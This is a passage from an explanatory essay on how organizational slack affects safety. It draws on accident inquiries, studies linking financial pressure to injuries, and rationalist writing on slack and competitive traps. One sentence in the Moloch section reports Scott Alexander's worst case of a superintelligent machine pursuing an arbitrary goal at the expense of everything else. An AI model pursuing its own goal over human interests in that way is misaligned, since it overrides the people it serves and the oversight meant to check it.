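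On one aircraft carrier that Rochlin and colleagues followed, the Navy shortened the preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money. The crew therefore had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise. They succeeded, but the researchers judged the risks to people and equipment "visibly higher". They warned that a "can-do" organization is reluctant to admit that it isn't ready until the situation is already dangerous.

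A redundant procedure can also outlive its purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* describes an inspecting officer who could find nobody to explain one part of a gun drill until a First World War veteran recognized it as holding the horses. The book suggests that high-reliability organizations probably keep some obsolete routines too. It also notes that the original research on these organizations covered subunits such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organization.

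A more serious limit, for anyone interested in competition, is that these organizations do not lose customers to a cheaper rival when they pay for spare capacity. Besides the Navy's carriers, the Berkeley group studied air traffic control, which a government agency ran, and the power grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, a regulated utility. The record of these organizations suggests that slack can support safety when someone is willing to pay for it, but gives little reason to expect a competitive firm to do so.

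Paul Schulman, a member of the wider Berkeley project, studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and concluded that money, time and staff were only part of what kept it safe. In *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993), he called these resource slack and distinguished them from control slack, which is the freedom to act without waiting for orders, and conceptual slack, which is having colleagues with different theories of how the plant works and what might go wrong.

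The carriers had all of these. Any sailor on the flight deck, even the most junior, must stop operations on seeing a danger, and is not punished if the alarm is false. New officers constantly arrive with fresh ideas and argue with long-serving petty officers who defend the established ways. Friedberg describes control slack in a less orderly setting, French hospitals during Covid. Experts expected the hospitals to collapse, but he says staff found hidden reserves once senior management and its paperwork were out of the way.

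A rich firm may still have little conceptual slack or control slack. It can afford a second engineer, but if both engineers trained under the same person and trust the same model of the plant, they are likely to miss the same fault. If neither is allowed to stop production without a vice-president's signature, the fault may cause damage before they get it.

### The drift toward the boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered the most influential account of how organizations lose their safety margins. His 1997 paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* represents an organization's work as a point moving within a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first boundary, the staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

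The way work is done shifts because people have many ways to do their jobs and keep trying variations. Rasmussen compares this to the random jostling of gas molecules, except that workers look for ways that take less effort and managers press for ways that cost less. Together, these pressures move the work away from overload and bankruptcy and toward the safety boundary. Managers see costs every month and workers feel fatigue every day, but neither can easily see how close they are to an accident.

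Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a hazard arises 100 times a year and causes an accident only if three independent safeguards all fail, each of which fails one time in 100. The plant can expect one accident in 10,000 years. If operators disable one safeguard because it keeps giving false alarms, the plant can expect one in 100 years, and nobody notices. If another department then saves money by neglecting a second safeguard, the plant can expect an accident every year. That department may have thought its saving harmless because it did not know the first safeguard was disabled. As Rasmussen puts it, how far one person can safely go depends on what others have already done to the defenses.

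Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. A shipyard had made the ship heavier by adding equipment, truck companies had overloaded their trucks, and the ferry had carried too many passengers. Managers had moved it to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to do its own work cheaply. He argues that if someone had prevented the slip that sank the ship, another would probably have caused an accident later.

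A safety margin can shrink for a long time because each reduction that isn't followed by an accident looks like evidence that the old margin was excessive. For example, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reports that the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets repeatedly violated design requirements before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. As the Shuttle kept returning safely, managers at NASA and the manufacturer came to regard the fault as an acceptable risk. The Shuttle had flown 24 missions before *Challenger* broke apart. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of destruction on every flight would complete 24 in a row about 38 percent of the time (0.96²⁴).

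Rasmussen doubted that wider margins alone would solve the problem, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns counter this, but only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice near it. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a large margin that would shrink unpredictably. This approach is plausible for a pressure vessel, whose bursting point engineers can estimate, but less helpful when a technology is so new that nobody knows where the boundary is.

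The model is a metaphor supported by accident cases, and Rasmussen did not measure the pressures it describes. He blames an "aggressive, competitive environment" for several disasters, but his list includes Chernobyl, a state-owned reactor in a planned economy. Production targets and tired staff can evidently push work toward the boundary without commercial rivals.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch and damaged its heat protection. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Shuttle program's purchasing power had fallen by 40 percent over the previous decade, and NASA had repeatedly taken money from the program to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. To save money, NASA had also cut the workforce and given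 contractors many tasks, including some safety oversight. The board also said that budget cuts had left the safety system without enough people, independence or authority. Board member John Logsdon told FlightGlobal that the cuts had "left too little margin for robust operations".

The board gave equal prominence to other causes. It said that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Managers were under pressure to deliver a part of the Space Station by a fixed date, and they treated an experimental vehicle as if it were routine. Uncertainty over how long the Shuttle would fly had delayed safety upgrades. Shortly before the report came out, Pianin (2003) wrote in *Panelist Faults NASA Cutbacks* that the board had found no evidence that the cuts led directly to the disaster.

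The cuts of the 1990s can't be the whole explanation, because the board found that schedule pressure and silent safety staff were already present at the time of *Challenger*. A shortage of slack could still be part of the explanation, since the earlier inquiry had found that the rising number of flights compressed training and left NASA short of spare parts. In both periods the schedule was too ambitious for the resources available, first because flights increased and later because money fell.

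The board traced NASA's budget problems to a loss of competition. The agency could justify large budgets while the United States was racing the Soviet Union, but not after the Cold War ended. Its leaders kept their ambitions and tried to do more with less money. A race can therefore bring in resources as well as consume them, though the flight schedule determines how much of the money becomes spare capacity.

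### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess escaped through a blowdown drum, an old vessel that vented straight into the air, and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the drum.

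The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed cost pressure more directly than the *Columbia* investigators had. It found that cost-cutting by Amoco, the previous owner, and then by BP had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". Soon after the two companies merged in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at its refineries. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that in late 2004, managers set a "challenge" to cut a further 25 percent in 2005. The cuts left the refinery with fewer operators, a smaller training budget and less maintenance. Attempts to replace the drum, which dated from the 1950s, also failed because of cost.

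BP disputed this. A spokesman told EHS Today that the company's investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes. The board also named weak oversight by regulators and a poor safety culture. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) notes that BP's internal audits had already found many of the problems.

Some of the failures had little to do with money. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues as Organizational Issues Are Probed*, the same drum released flammable vapor eight times between 1994 and 2004, and it caught fire twice. After a release in 1994, a superintendent was supposed to have someone check whether the drum was adequate, but nobody finished the task or followed up. Checking one drum would have been cheap, and the lapse began before BP owned the plant.

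BP did work on safety, but on the wrong hazards. In CBS News' *Report Chides BP Over Fatal Fire* (2006), the board's chairwoman says that many of BP's measures aimed to make workers follow procedures and to reduce everyday injuries, while the risk of a catastrophe remained. Falls and cuts happen often enough for managers to see the numbers improve, but a refinery can go years without an explosion. The refinery lacked spare capacity even though BP, one of the world's largest companies, could easily have afforded more operators and a new drum.

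*On the Edge* argues that investigators usually underrate resources as a cause of accidents because budget decisions lie further back in the chain of causes than operators' mistakes. It adds that organizations with ample resources may still use them badly. Both points fit Texas City. But an inquiry that starts from an accident can't show how many organizations made similar cuts without having one, so it can't measure how much a cut raises the risk. Statistical comparisons of many firms are better suited to measuring that.

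### When extra safeguards backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure. One of them might be working for the terrorists, and a single traitor can defeat the whole force. Guards may also become lazy if they expect colleagues to deal with any trouble. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks elsewhere.

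These problems also affect machines. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which could lose all three of its hydraulic lines at once. In *On the Brink*, The American Scholar's review of a book about nuclear weapons accidents, Sagan also raises the problem noted earlier in intensive care units, that each added precaution makes a system more complex.

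It is hard to know how strong these effects are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a guard working alone would stop an attack 75 percent of the time, and that each additional guard would lower every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough to stop the attack, the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of guards and *e* is the effectiveness of each.

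| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's subtraction rule but almost certain to succeed under the mildest rule. Bunn thinks subtraction is less plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that performance collapses beyond a handful of guards.

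He also gives reasons why extra guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. They might stand and fight if the force were larger. A larger force also makes it possible to require at least two people for every critical task. Three attackers may well defeat five guards if one of the guards is a traitor, but one traitor among twenty would make little difference.

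Bunn also warns about how organizations expand their guard forces. If they hire in a hurry, they may check backgrounds less carefully and shorten training. If they just make existing guards work longer hours, the guards are tired, and the employer has put more of them on duty by using up their slack. He recommends settling the question with mock attacks on forces of different sizes. People independent of the guards should design the tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

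*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two. Extra guards could reduce security through common-cause failure, while shirking mostly wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse. This suggests that the independence of a second safeguard matters more than a slight drop in people's effort. The carriers apply the same principle by having separate teams in separate compartments set the four landing engines, so one team's mistake is unlikely to affect the others.

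Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended. If the design is wrong, three reliable copies will all do the same wrong thing. Extra copies therefore protect well against parts that wear out at random, but poorly against a mistaken idea of how the system behaves. Schulman's conceptual slack is more useful against that kind of mistake.

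### Slack that managers can defend

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how systems cope with surprises, have tried to work out which slack an organization needs and how to keep it. Saurin (2017) argues in *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack* that lean methods can strip complex projects, such as those in construction, of the slack they need to handle unexpected problems. He says that lean theory does not adequately explain how to trade slack against efficiency, and that it deals mostly with time and inventories, although other resources can also serve as slack.

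*A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems* (Saurin and Werle, 2017) proposes an eleven-step procedure for finding gaps in slack. It puts different kinds of slack on a common scale and ranks the sources of trouble by how well the existing slack covers them. In the earlier chemical plant example, the ranking would show that the plant has no cover if its only safety engineer falls ill, which would make it harder to call a second engineer wasteful. The procedure helps managers decide what slack they need, but the paper does not show that organizations that follow it have fewer accidents.

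A reserve that sits idle is still hard to protect. *Making room for slack*, the outline of a conference panel, warns that managers will probably see a fixed buffer as waste and take it for other projects. The alternative is a shared reserve that people borrow from as needed, which costs more to design but less to run. Queueing theory supports sharing. If two engineers who are each 95 percent busy work from a single pile of reports, the average report takes about 10 days, instead of 20 with separate piles.

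Sharing a reserve helps much less when everyone needs it at once. A hospital that lends nurses between wards can cope when one ward has a bad night, but an epidemic fills every ward at the same time. Staff may then cover the gap by working harder. *From Threatening Chaos to Temporary Order through a Complex Process of Adaptation*, a study of intensive care during the Covid pandemic, calls this a fragile way to keep patients safe, because managers can mistake individuals' extra effort for spare capacity in the hospital. Managers who make that mistake may see no need to hire anyone before the next epidemic.

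## Do firms under financial pressure have more accidents?

To find out whether financial pressure makes accidents more likely, researchers have compared accident and injury rates across many firms and years.

A firm can be under financial pressure because it has too little money for precautions, or because it has plenty of money but is slightly short of a profit target that its managers are determined to hit. Rich firms usually set higher targets, so they can be as close to missing them as poor firms are. More money would help a firm that can't afford precautions, but it might do little for one that is chasing a target.

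### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and taxes) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, the hazards of flying in Alaska, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year, such as better air traffic control.

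A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of how much margins varied in the sample) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

Bad managers could produce this correlation by both losing money and neglecting safety. Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of lasting differences in management quality, and the link became stronger. A change of management could still explain it, since a bad new chief executive might damage profits one year and safety the next.

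The link was strongest at the smaller airlines. Among those with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, each extra point of margin went with 2.0 to 2.8 percent fewer accidents, depending on the model, while the six largest showed no clear relation. Accidents were too rare to establish that the groups differed, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no death, serious injury or major damage. These were nearly 30 times as common. Between 1981 and 1986, an extra point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but the largest airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year. The second explanation would mean that they have more potential slack.

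Rose also tested working capital, the excess of current assets over current liabilities, which is closer to unabsorbed slack than profit is. More working capital was associated with fewer incidents at medium-sized airlines but more at small and large ones. Her data therefore support the claim that profitable airlines are safer more strongly than the claim that airlines with spare cash are.

### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

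*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. The sample covers 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms, with about 4 injuries a year per 100 workers. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, or one standard deviation, the injury rate at the same workplace was 5.6 percent higher the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Debt predicted injuries up to two years later, but injuries didn't predict later debt, so firms probably weren't borrowing to pay for injuries.

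Borrowing uses up potential slack. Cash is the standard example of unabsorbed slack, and its link to injuries was less consistent. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace across years.

Firms choose how much to borrow, and the choice may depend on something that also affects safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events outside firms' control that changed their cash flow. In 2004 a US law let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due then. When the price of oil rose, oil companies had more money to spend on their other businesses.

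| Event | Effect on exposed firms | Injuries, per standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | More cash | 8.7% fewer | Weaker result when both groups come from the same industry |
| Credit crisis | Less cash | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price rises | More cash | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 exposed workplaces, owned by 19 firms |

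The percentages are extrapolations. After the tax holiday, for example, injuries at the exposed firms fell by only about 2.4 percent relative to similar workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that the firms' cash flow had risen by about 28 percent of a standard deviation, and scaled the effect up to a full standard deviation. Each comparison is weak by itself, but the three events affected largely different firms, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

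These results complicate Jensen's argument that debt disciplines managers. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety deteriorated after firms violated loan covenants, which are conditions such as a ceiling on total debt. A violation gives lenders more control over the firm, and the paper attributes the deterioration to their pressure to cut costs. Lenders may prevent waste such as a lavish head office, but they apparently also reduce spending that protects workers. Cohn and Wardlaw mention one contrary study, in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, but its sample was small and it didn't compare each firm with itself over time.

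Extra money may not improve safety if it comes with a reason to produce more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied metal mines in the United States, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rise, a mine can afford more precautions, but stopping work to take them also costs more. A one-day halt to repair a tunnel costs $100,000 if a day's output earns that much profit, and $200,000 if the profit doubles. Charles and colleagues found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. Shocks that raised a mine's cash flow without making its output more valuable reduced injuries. The oil result fits this pattern because Cohn and Wardlaw left out the oil-producing sites, so the workplaces they studied received money from the oil boom without having to pump more oil.

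Money also can't fully replace spare capacity in the work itself. *The differing impacts of operational and financial slack on occupational safety* (Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues, 2017) separates financial slack from operational slack, typically inventory, in data on 3,945 listed US firms. Cuts in operational slack harmed workers, but less so in firms with more financial slack. When its stock runs out, a firm with money can perhaps hire temporary staff or pay for an urgent delivery instead of asking its existing workers to hurry.

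### One cent short of a forecast

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share, and investors can react severely when a company falls slightly short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports that eBay's share price fell 22 percent when its earnings per share for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below the forecast.

The temptation to postpone safety training is greatest when a company is close to its profit forecast, however rich the company is. Suppose a company with 100 million shares expects to miss its forecast by one cent a share. Ignoring tax, it needs another $1 million of profit, which it could find by postponing the training. That wouldn't be enough for a company that is 30 cents short and needs $30 million, and a company that is 30 cents ahead has no need to postpone anything.

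A cash reserve doesn't remove this temptation, because the training reduces reported profit even if the company pays for it with money it already has. The firm in the earlier examples could hold its 18 million in cash and still miss a forecast because it hired a second safety engineer.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at firms that met analysts' earnings forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents, with rates at firms that missed or did better. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 workers at firms that met or narrowly beat forecasts, and 3.69 at the others. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent, and UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of 5 to 15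 percent after controls.

At firms that met or narrowly beat forecasts, injuries were more common where output per worker was higher and where managers had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. This suggests that staff were working faster or longer and that managers were spending less on things like training and supervision. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe those cuts directly.

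Some firms narrowly beat a forecast by luck, without cutting corners, so the average increase of 12 percent in the injury rate may understate the effect at firms that do cut corners. If only a third of the firms had done so, their injury rate would have to be 36 percent higher to produce that average. The comparison group included firms that had narrowly missed the forecast, which were just as close to it. Being close to a forecast therefore seems to raise injury rates mainly when managers act to beat it, though managers at some of the firms that missed may have tried and failed.

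The effect was weaker where unions, insurers or government customers gave firms more reason to prevent injuries. Among firms that met or narrowly beat forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower at workplaces with a strong union presence and 4.8 percent lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance. Firms that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, since governments may refuse bids from companies with poor safety records.

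UCLA Anderson Review describes later studies that found similar effects. A 2022 paper reports that firms released 15 percent more toxic material when they were close to analysts' forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. A 2023 paper finds that injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit if the share price falls. By contrast, safety was better for two years after private-equity buyouts. Buyouts usually add debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that more debt should increase injuries. Safety may have improved despite the debt because the firms no longer had to meet analysts' forecasts, but private-equity owners also want a clean safety record when they sell.

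### Is it poverty or the target?

If a lack of money causes accidents, they should be most common at firms far below their targets and become steadily rarer as results improve. If the effort to hit a target causes accidents, they should be most common at firms close to that target.

Peter Madsen, then at Brigham Young University, tested this with data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) says he started from the behavioral theory of the firm, in which managers judge results against an aspiration level. In BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, he says airlines are safest when their results are much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation above or below an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 percent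 lower likelihood of an accident.

Madsen's result doesn't necessarily contradict Rose's. Rose's model assumed that each extra point of margin changed the accident rate by the same percentage, so it couldn't have revealed a peak near the target. If most airlines in her sample had margins above such a peak, she would still have found fewer accidents at higher margins. An airline can also have low profits and be close to its target, because managers adjust their targets to past results. After several bad years, they may strain to reach even a small profit.

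It is less obvious why an airline that is losing money should be safer than one close to its goal. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* describes research by Gaba and Greve on airlines' decisions to buy and sell aircraft. Top managers at less profitable airlines took more care over safety because an accident could threaten the firm's survival. Greve warns that employees below them may still cut costs without seeing how this affects safety. An airline in trouble could therefore choose its aircraft more carefully but neglect their maintenance.

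Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, found the opposite of Madsen's pattern. They matched 187 British manufacturers convicted of breaking safety or environmental rules with similar firms that had no convictions, and compared each firm's return on assets with its own past results and its industry's average. The further a firm was from either benchmark, above or below, the more likely it was to have a conviction. Slack generally didn't prevent this, especially at firms doing well. Larger inventories weakened the link for firms that had fallen below their past results, but spare plant capacity did not.

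This is weaker evidence against Madsen than it first appears. In the raw data, convictions had almost no correlation with distance from either benchmark. The pattern appeared only after adjusting for firm size, wages and other factors, so it depends heavily on the model. Convictions are also an indirect measure of danger. British firms reported about 70,000 accidents in 2017–18, but only 493 firms were found guilty of a breach.

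The evidence suggests that lack of money and pressure to meet targets both matter, rather than just one of them. Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on cash shocks are hard to explain if money makes no difference, but money alone doesn't easily explain Caskey and Ozel's results. A better test would sort firms by both their reserves and their distance from a target, then compare accidents at rich firms near their targets with accidents at poor firms far from theirs.

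### From injuries to disasters

Researchers study injuries because there are enough of them to compare. If financial pressure raises a risk by 12 percent, a researcher needs about 1,200 events in each of two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. At 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, each group would need a year of records on 30,000 workers. For a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 years of a plant's operation, each group would need 12 million plant-years. Rose's thirty years of data contain roughly 980 accidents, of which only about 120 were fatal. Fatal accidents also became less common as margins rose, but her estimate of the effect is imprecise.

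Injury rates are a poor substitute for the missing data on disasters, as the Texas City explosion illustrates. A worker who hurries is more likely to fall, but whether a tower overfills depends more on instruments, maintenance and design. A firm could reduce falls by slowing the pace of work while still postponing the replacement of an old vessel.

Changes in reporting can also distort the results. A struggling firm may hide injuries, which would make the measured effect of pressure smaller than the true one. Rose makes this point about incidents at small airlines, and relies more on accidents because they are difficult to conceal. Firms may also underreport hours, which makes the number of injuries per hour look higher than it is. Another study in UCLA Anderson Review's survey finds that firms that just meet forecasts are nearly 14 percent more likely to commit wage theft, which includes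 making staff underreport their hours. Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries per hour worked, so their results could overstate the effect of debt if indebted firms also underreport hours.

The percentages from these studies therefore can't be applied to disasters, where the effect could be larger. In a plant with three independent safeguards, a 12 percent rise in the failure rate of each would make an accident about 40 percent more likely (1.12³ ≈ 1.40). The increase would be greater if the same tired crew maintained all three, because the safeguards would no longer fail independently.

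Firms' reason for cutting precautions against ordinary injuries also applies to rare disasters, and is probably stronger there. Safety spending costs money now, while its benefits come later and are hard to see. When a firm neglects ordinary hazards, the resulting injuries cost it money fairly soon. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a firm roughly $99,000, though they stress that this figure depends on many assumptions. But a firm that neglects a rare hazard may pay nothing for decades. If the disaster then does $1 billion of damage and the firm is worth $100 million, its shareholders lose at most the $100 million, so they have less reason to prevent it than society does.

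For the same reason, some of the protections that Caskey and Ozel identified may not work against disasters. An insurer can raise a firm's premium after a year with many injuries, but a plant that is becoming more likely to have its first explosion may still have an excellent claims record. A union or a government customer would have to look for the hazard itself, since the injury figures may not reveal it. Managers may also be under pressure to meet a target that isn't financial, such as the Space Station deadline that NASA's managers faced before the *Columbia* accident. More cash would not have moved that deadline.

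## What rationalist writers mean by slack

Cyert and March's slack consists only of the resources a firm has left after necessary payments. The rationalists, a community of bloggers and forum users interested in how people reason and make decisions, use the word more broadly. In 2017 one of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behavior, and LessWrong, the community's main forum, still uses this definition in its entry on the term. A lack of money can be a binding constraint, but so can a promise, a dress code or a deadline that money can't move. Project managers use the word in a similar way, for the time a task can slip before it delays the rest of the project.

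This definition applies to individuals as well as firms, so it can help explain why someone who sees a danger does or doesn't act on it. Slack in this sense is harder to measure than a firm's surplus. Later writers have extended the word to whole species and civilizations.

### Why a lack of slack can be a trap

Mowshowitz claims that a lack of slack "compounds and traps". He offers no model, but debt shows how this could happen. Suppose a worker has to borrow $500 at 10 percent a month for a car repair, so the first month's interest is $50. If she can spare $60 a month, she clears the debt in 19 months. If she can spare only $40, the debt grows every month. A colleague with $500 in the bank pays no interest. A shortage of time can work the same way. The overworked safety engineer in the earlier example could reduce her workload by training an assistant, but she would need a free week to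 do it.

Mowshowitz also claims that slack lets people do the right thing. In the passage LessWrong quotes, he says people with slack can be honest, stand by their friends and keep to a code. An engineer who would lose her house if she lost her job has a strong reason not to report her boss, while one with two years' savings can take the risk. He goes further, saying that only people with slack can be righteous. This is an exaggeration, because some whistleblowers have spoken up knowing it would ruin them. Slack makes it easier to act well but doesn't make anyone want to, as Mowshowitz accepts when he says people with slack can also choose not to do these things. Jensen's managers, for example, have slack in the form of spare cash and spend it on bad acquisitions.

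Mowshowitz also suggests why people hide their slack. If an office gives extra work to whoever has free time, people soon learn to look busy. In some workplaces, visible free time is taken as a sign of disloyalty. This resembles the budget padding that Sigerstad describes. As a result, a manager who tries to find out how much slack a team has may get a false answer.

He advises keeping some slack in normal times and using it only when the purpose is worth it. One of his readers proposed a more exact rule, to run at about 60 percent of capacity. The queueing model described earlier does not support that particular number, because delay in the model rises smoothly with load, and the best load depends on how much harm a delay does.

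### Which constraints bind

A later philosophical defense of Mowshowitz's definition starts by noting that not every constraint binds. Anatole France joked that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. That law restricts both, but it changes the behavior only of people with nowhere else to sleep. A constraint can also matter without changing current behavior. If a bank cancels a credit line that a firm isn't using, the firm carries on as before, but it will have fewer choices if sales fall.

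Suppose the safety engineer has 40 hours and $10,000 a week for inspections, and each inspection takes 4 hours and costs $500. She has enough money for 20 inspections but only enough time for 10. Time is the binding constraint, so another $10,000 would not allow more inspections unless she could pay someone else to do them. How much slack she has depends on how her constraints combine, so it can't be measured by counting them.

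She could gain slack in any of these ways:

- The regulator removes a constraint, for example by requiring inspections every quarter instead of every month.
- She builds up a buffer by getting three weeks ahead of schedule.
- She gains an option, such as a contractor who can do inspections at short notice.

The effects on safety could be quite different. Requiring fewer inspections might leave corrosion undiscovered for longer, whereas a buffer or a contractor would give her more time without reducing inspections.

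Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected that "absence of binding constraints" is just another name for freedom. One suggested defining slack as spare resources kept for future opportunities. Mowshowitz replied that a person who has to wear a suit lacks slack even if they aren't short of any resource, and that being able to earn or trade for something can be as good as having it in reserve. He also thought "freedom" had too many other meanings to be helpful.

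Another philosophical argument for distinguishing slack from freedom is that a buffer can increase slack without lifting any prohibition. A homeless man who gets a house is still forbidden to sleep under bridges, but the ban no longer affects him. Discussions of freedom also tend to concern limits that other people impose, while slack also depends on limits set by nature and by one's own commitments. The parents of a newborn have very little slack, but few people would call them unfree. The two ideas therefore differ in emphasis, though less so for philosophers who regard poverty itself as a loss of freedom.

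For competing firms, the most important part of this analysis is that removing a constraint can leave everyone with less slack. Suppose a law closes two rival shops on Sundays, and the government repeals it. Opening on Sunday costs a shop 2 in wages and takes 5 in profit from the other shop if that shop stays closed. A shop that opens alone therefore gains 3. If both open, neither takes profit from the other and each loses 2, which is better than losing 5 by staying closed. Each owner therefore opens whatever the other does. Although the repeal only gave them an extra choice, both end up with less money and no free day.

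New technology can have the same effect. A mobile phone lets an engineer leave the house while she waits for a call, but once everyone has one, her employer may expect her to answer at any time.

Both shopkeepers would gain from a rule that binds all competitors, such as the old Sunday law. But customers would lose some convenience, so the shopkeepers' loss of slack doesn't prove that repealing the law was a mistake.

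### Abundance and its limits

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, calls situations like the shopkeepers' "multipolar traps". In such a trap, each competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something it values, but once all have sacrificed it, nobody is ahead. He names the process after Moloch, a god to whom parents are said to have sacrificed their children.

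Alexander thinks only a few things hold it back. One is excess resources, since a firm that earns far more than it needs can keep a costly safety practice that its rivals have dropped. Another is physical limits, since exhausted workers produce less. Competition may also reward things people want, as when shops compete for customers by improving their service. And competitors can coordinate, usually through a government. He argues that technological change will weaken all these protections. In the worst case, he says, a superintelligent machine would pursue some arbitrary goal at the expense of everything else.

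*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It suggests that the outlook improves greatly if they are only 95 percent selfish. A firm might be called 95 percent selfish if it gives other people's losses 5 percent of the weight of its own. In an earlier example, a safety project would have cost shareholders a net 0.5 million and spared others 2.5 million of expected harm. Such a firm would count that harm as only 0.125 million and still refuse the project. It would accept if the project spared others more than 10 million of expected harm. A little concern for others could therefore change a firm's decision where a disaster would be very large, but a firm with no slack may be unable to afford the 0.5 million even if its managers want to spend it.

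The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that today's abundance is temporary. He called the present era a "dream time" because wealth cushions people's mistakes and "we can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs" (quoted in his *Dreamtime Drift*). People stay rich only as long as production keeps ahead of population. Richer nations have fewer children, but Hanson points to much faster-growing groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America. If a group of 50,000 doubled every 20 years, it would number 8 billion in about 350 years. He expects our distant descendants to live much closer to subsistence, as our distant ancestors did, and to behave in ways better adapted to survival.

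The arithmetic works only if the group keeps both its birth rate and its members for centuries, and the group may not, because its children may leave or adopt their neighbors' habits. The argument is also no reason to expect abundance to end soon.

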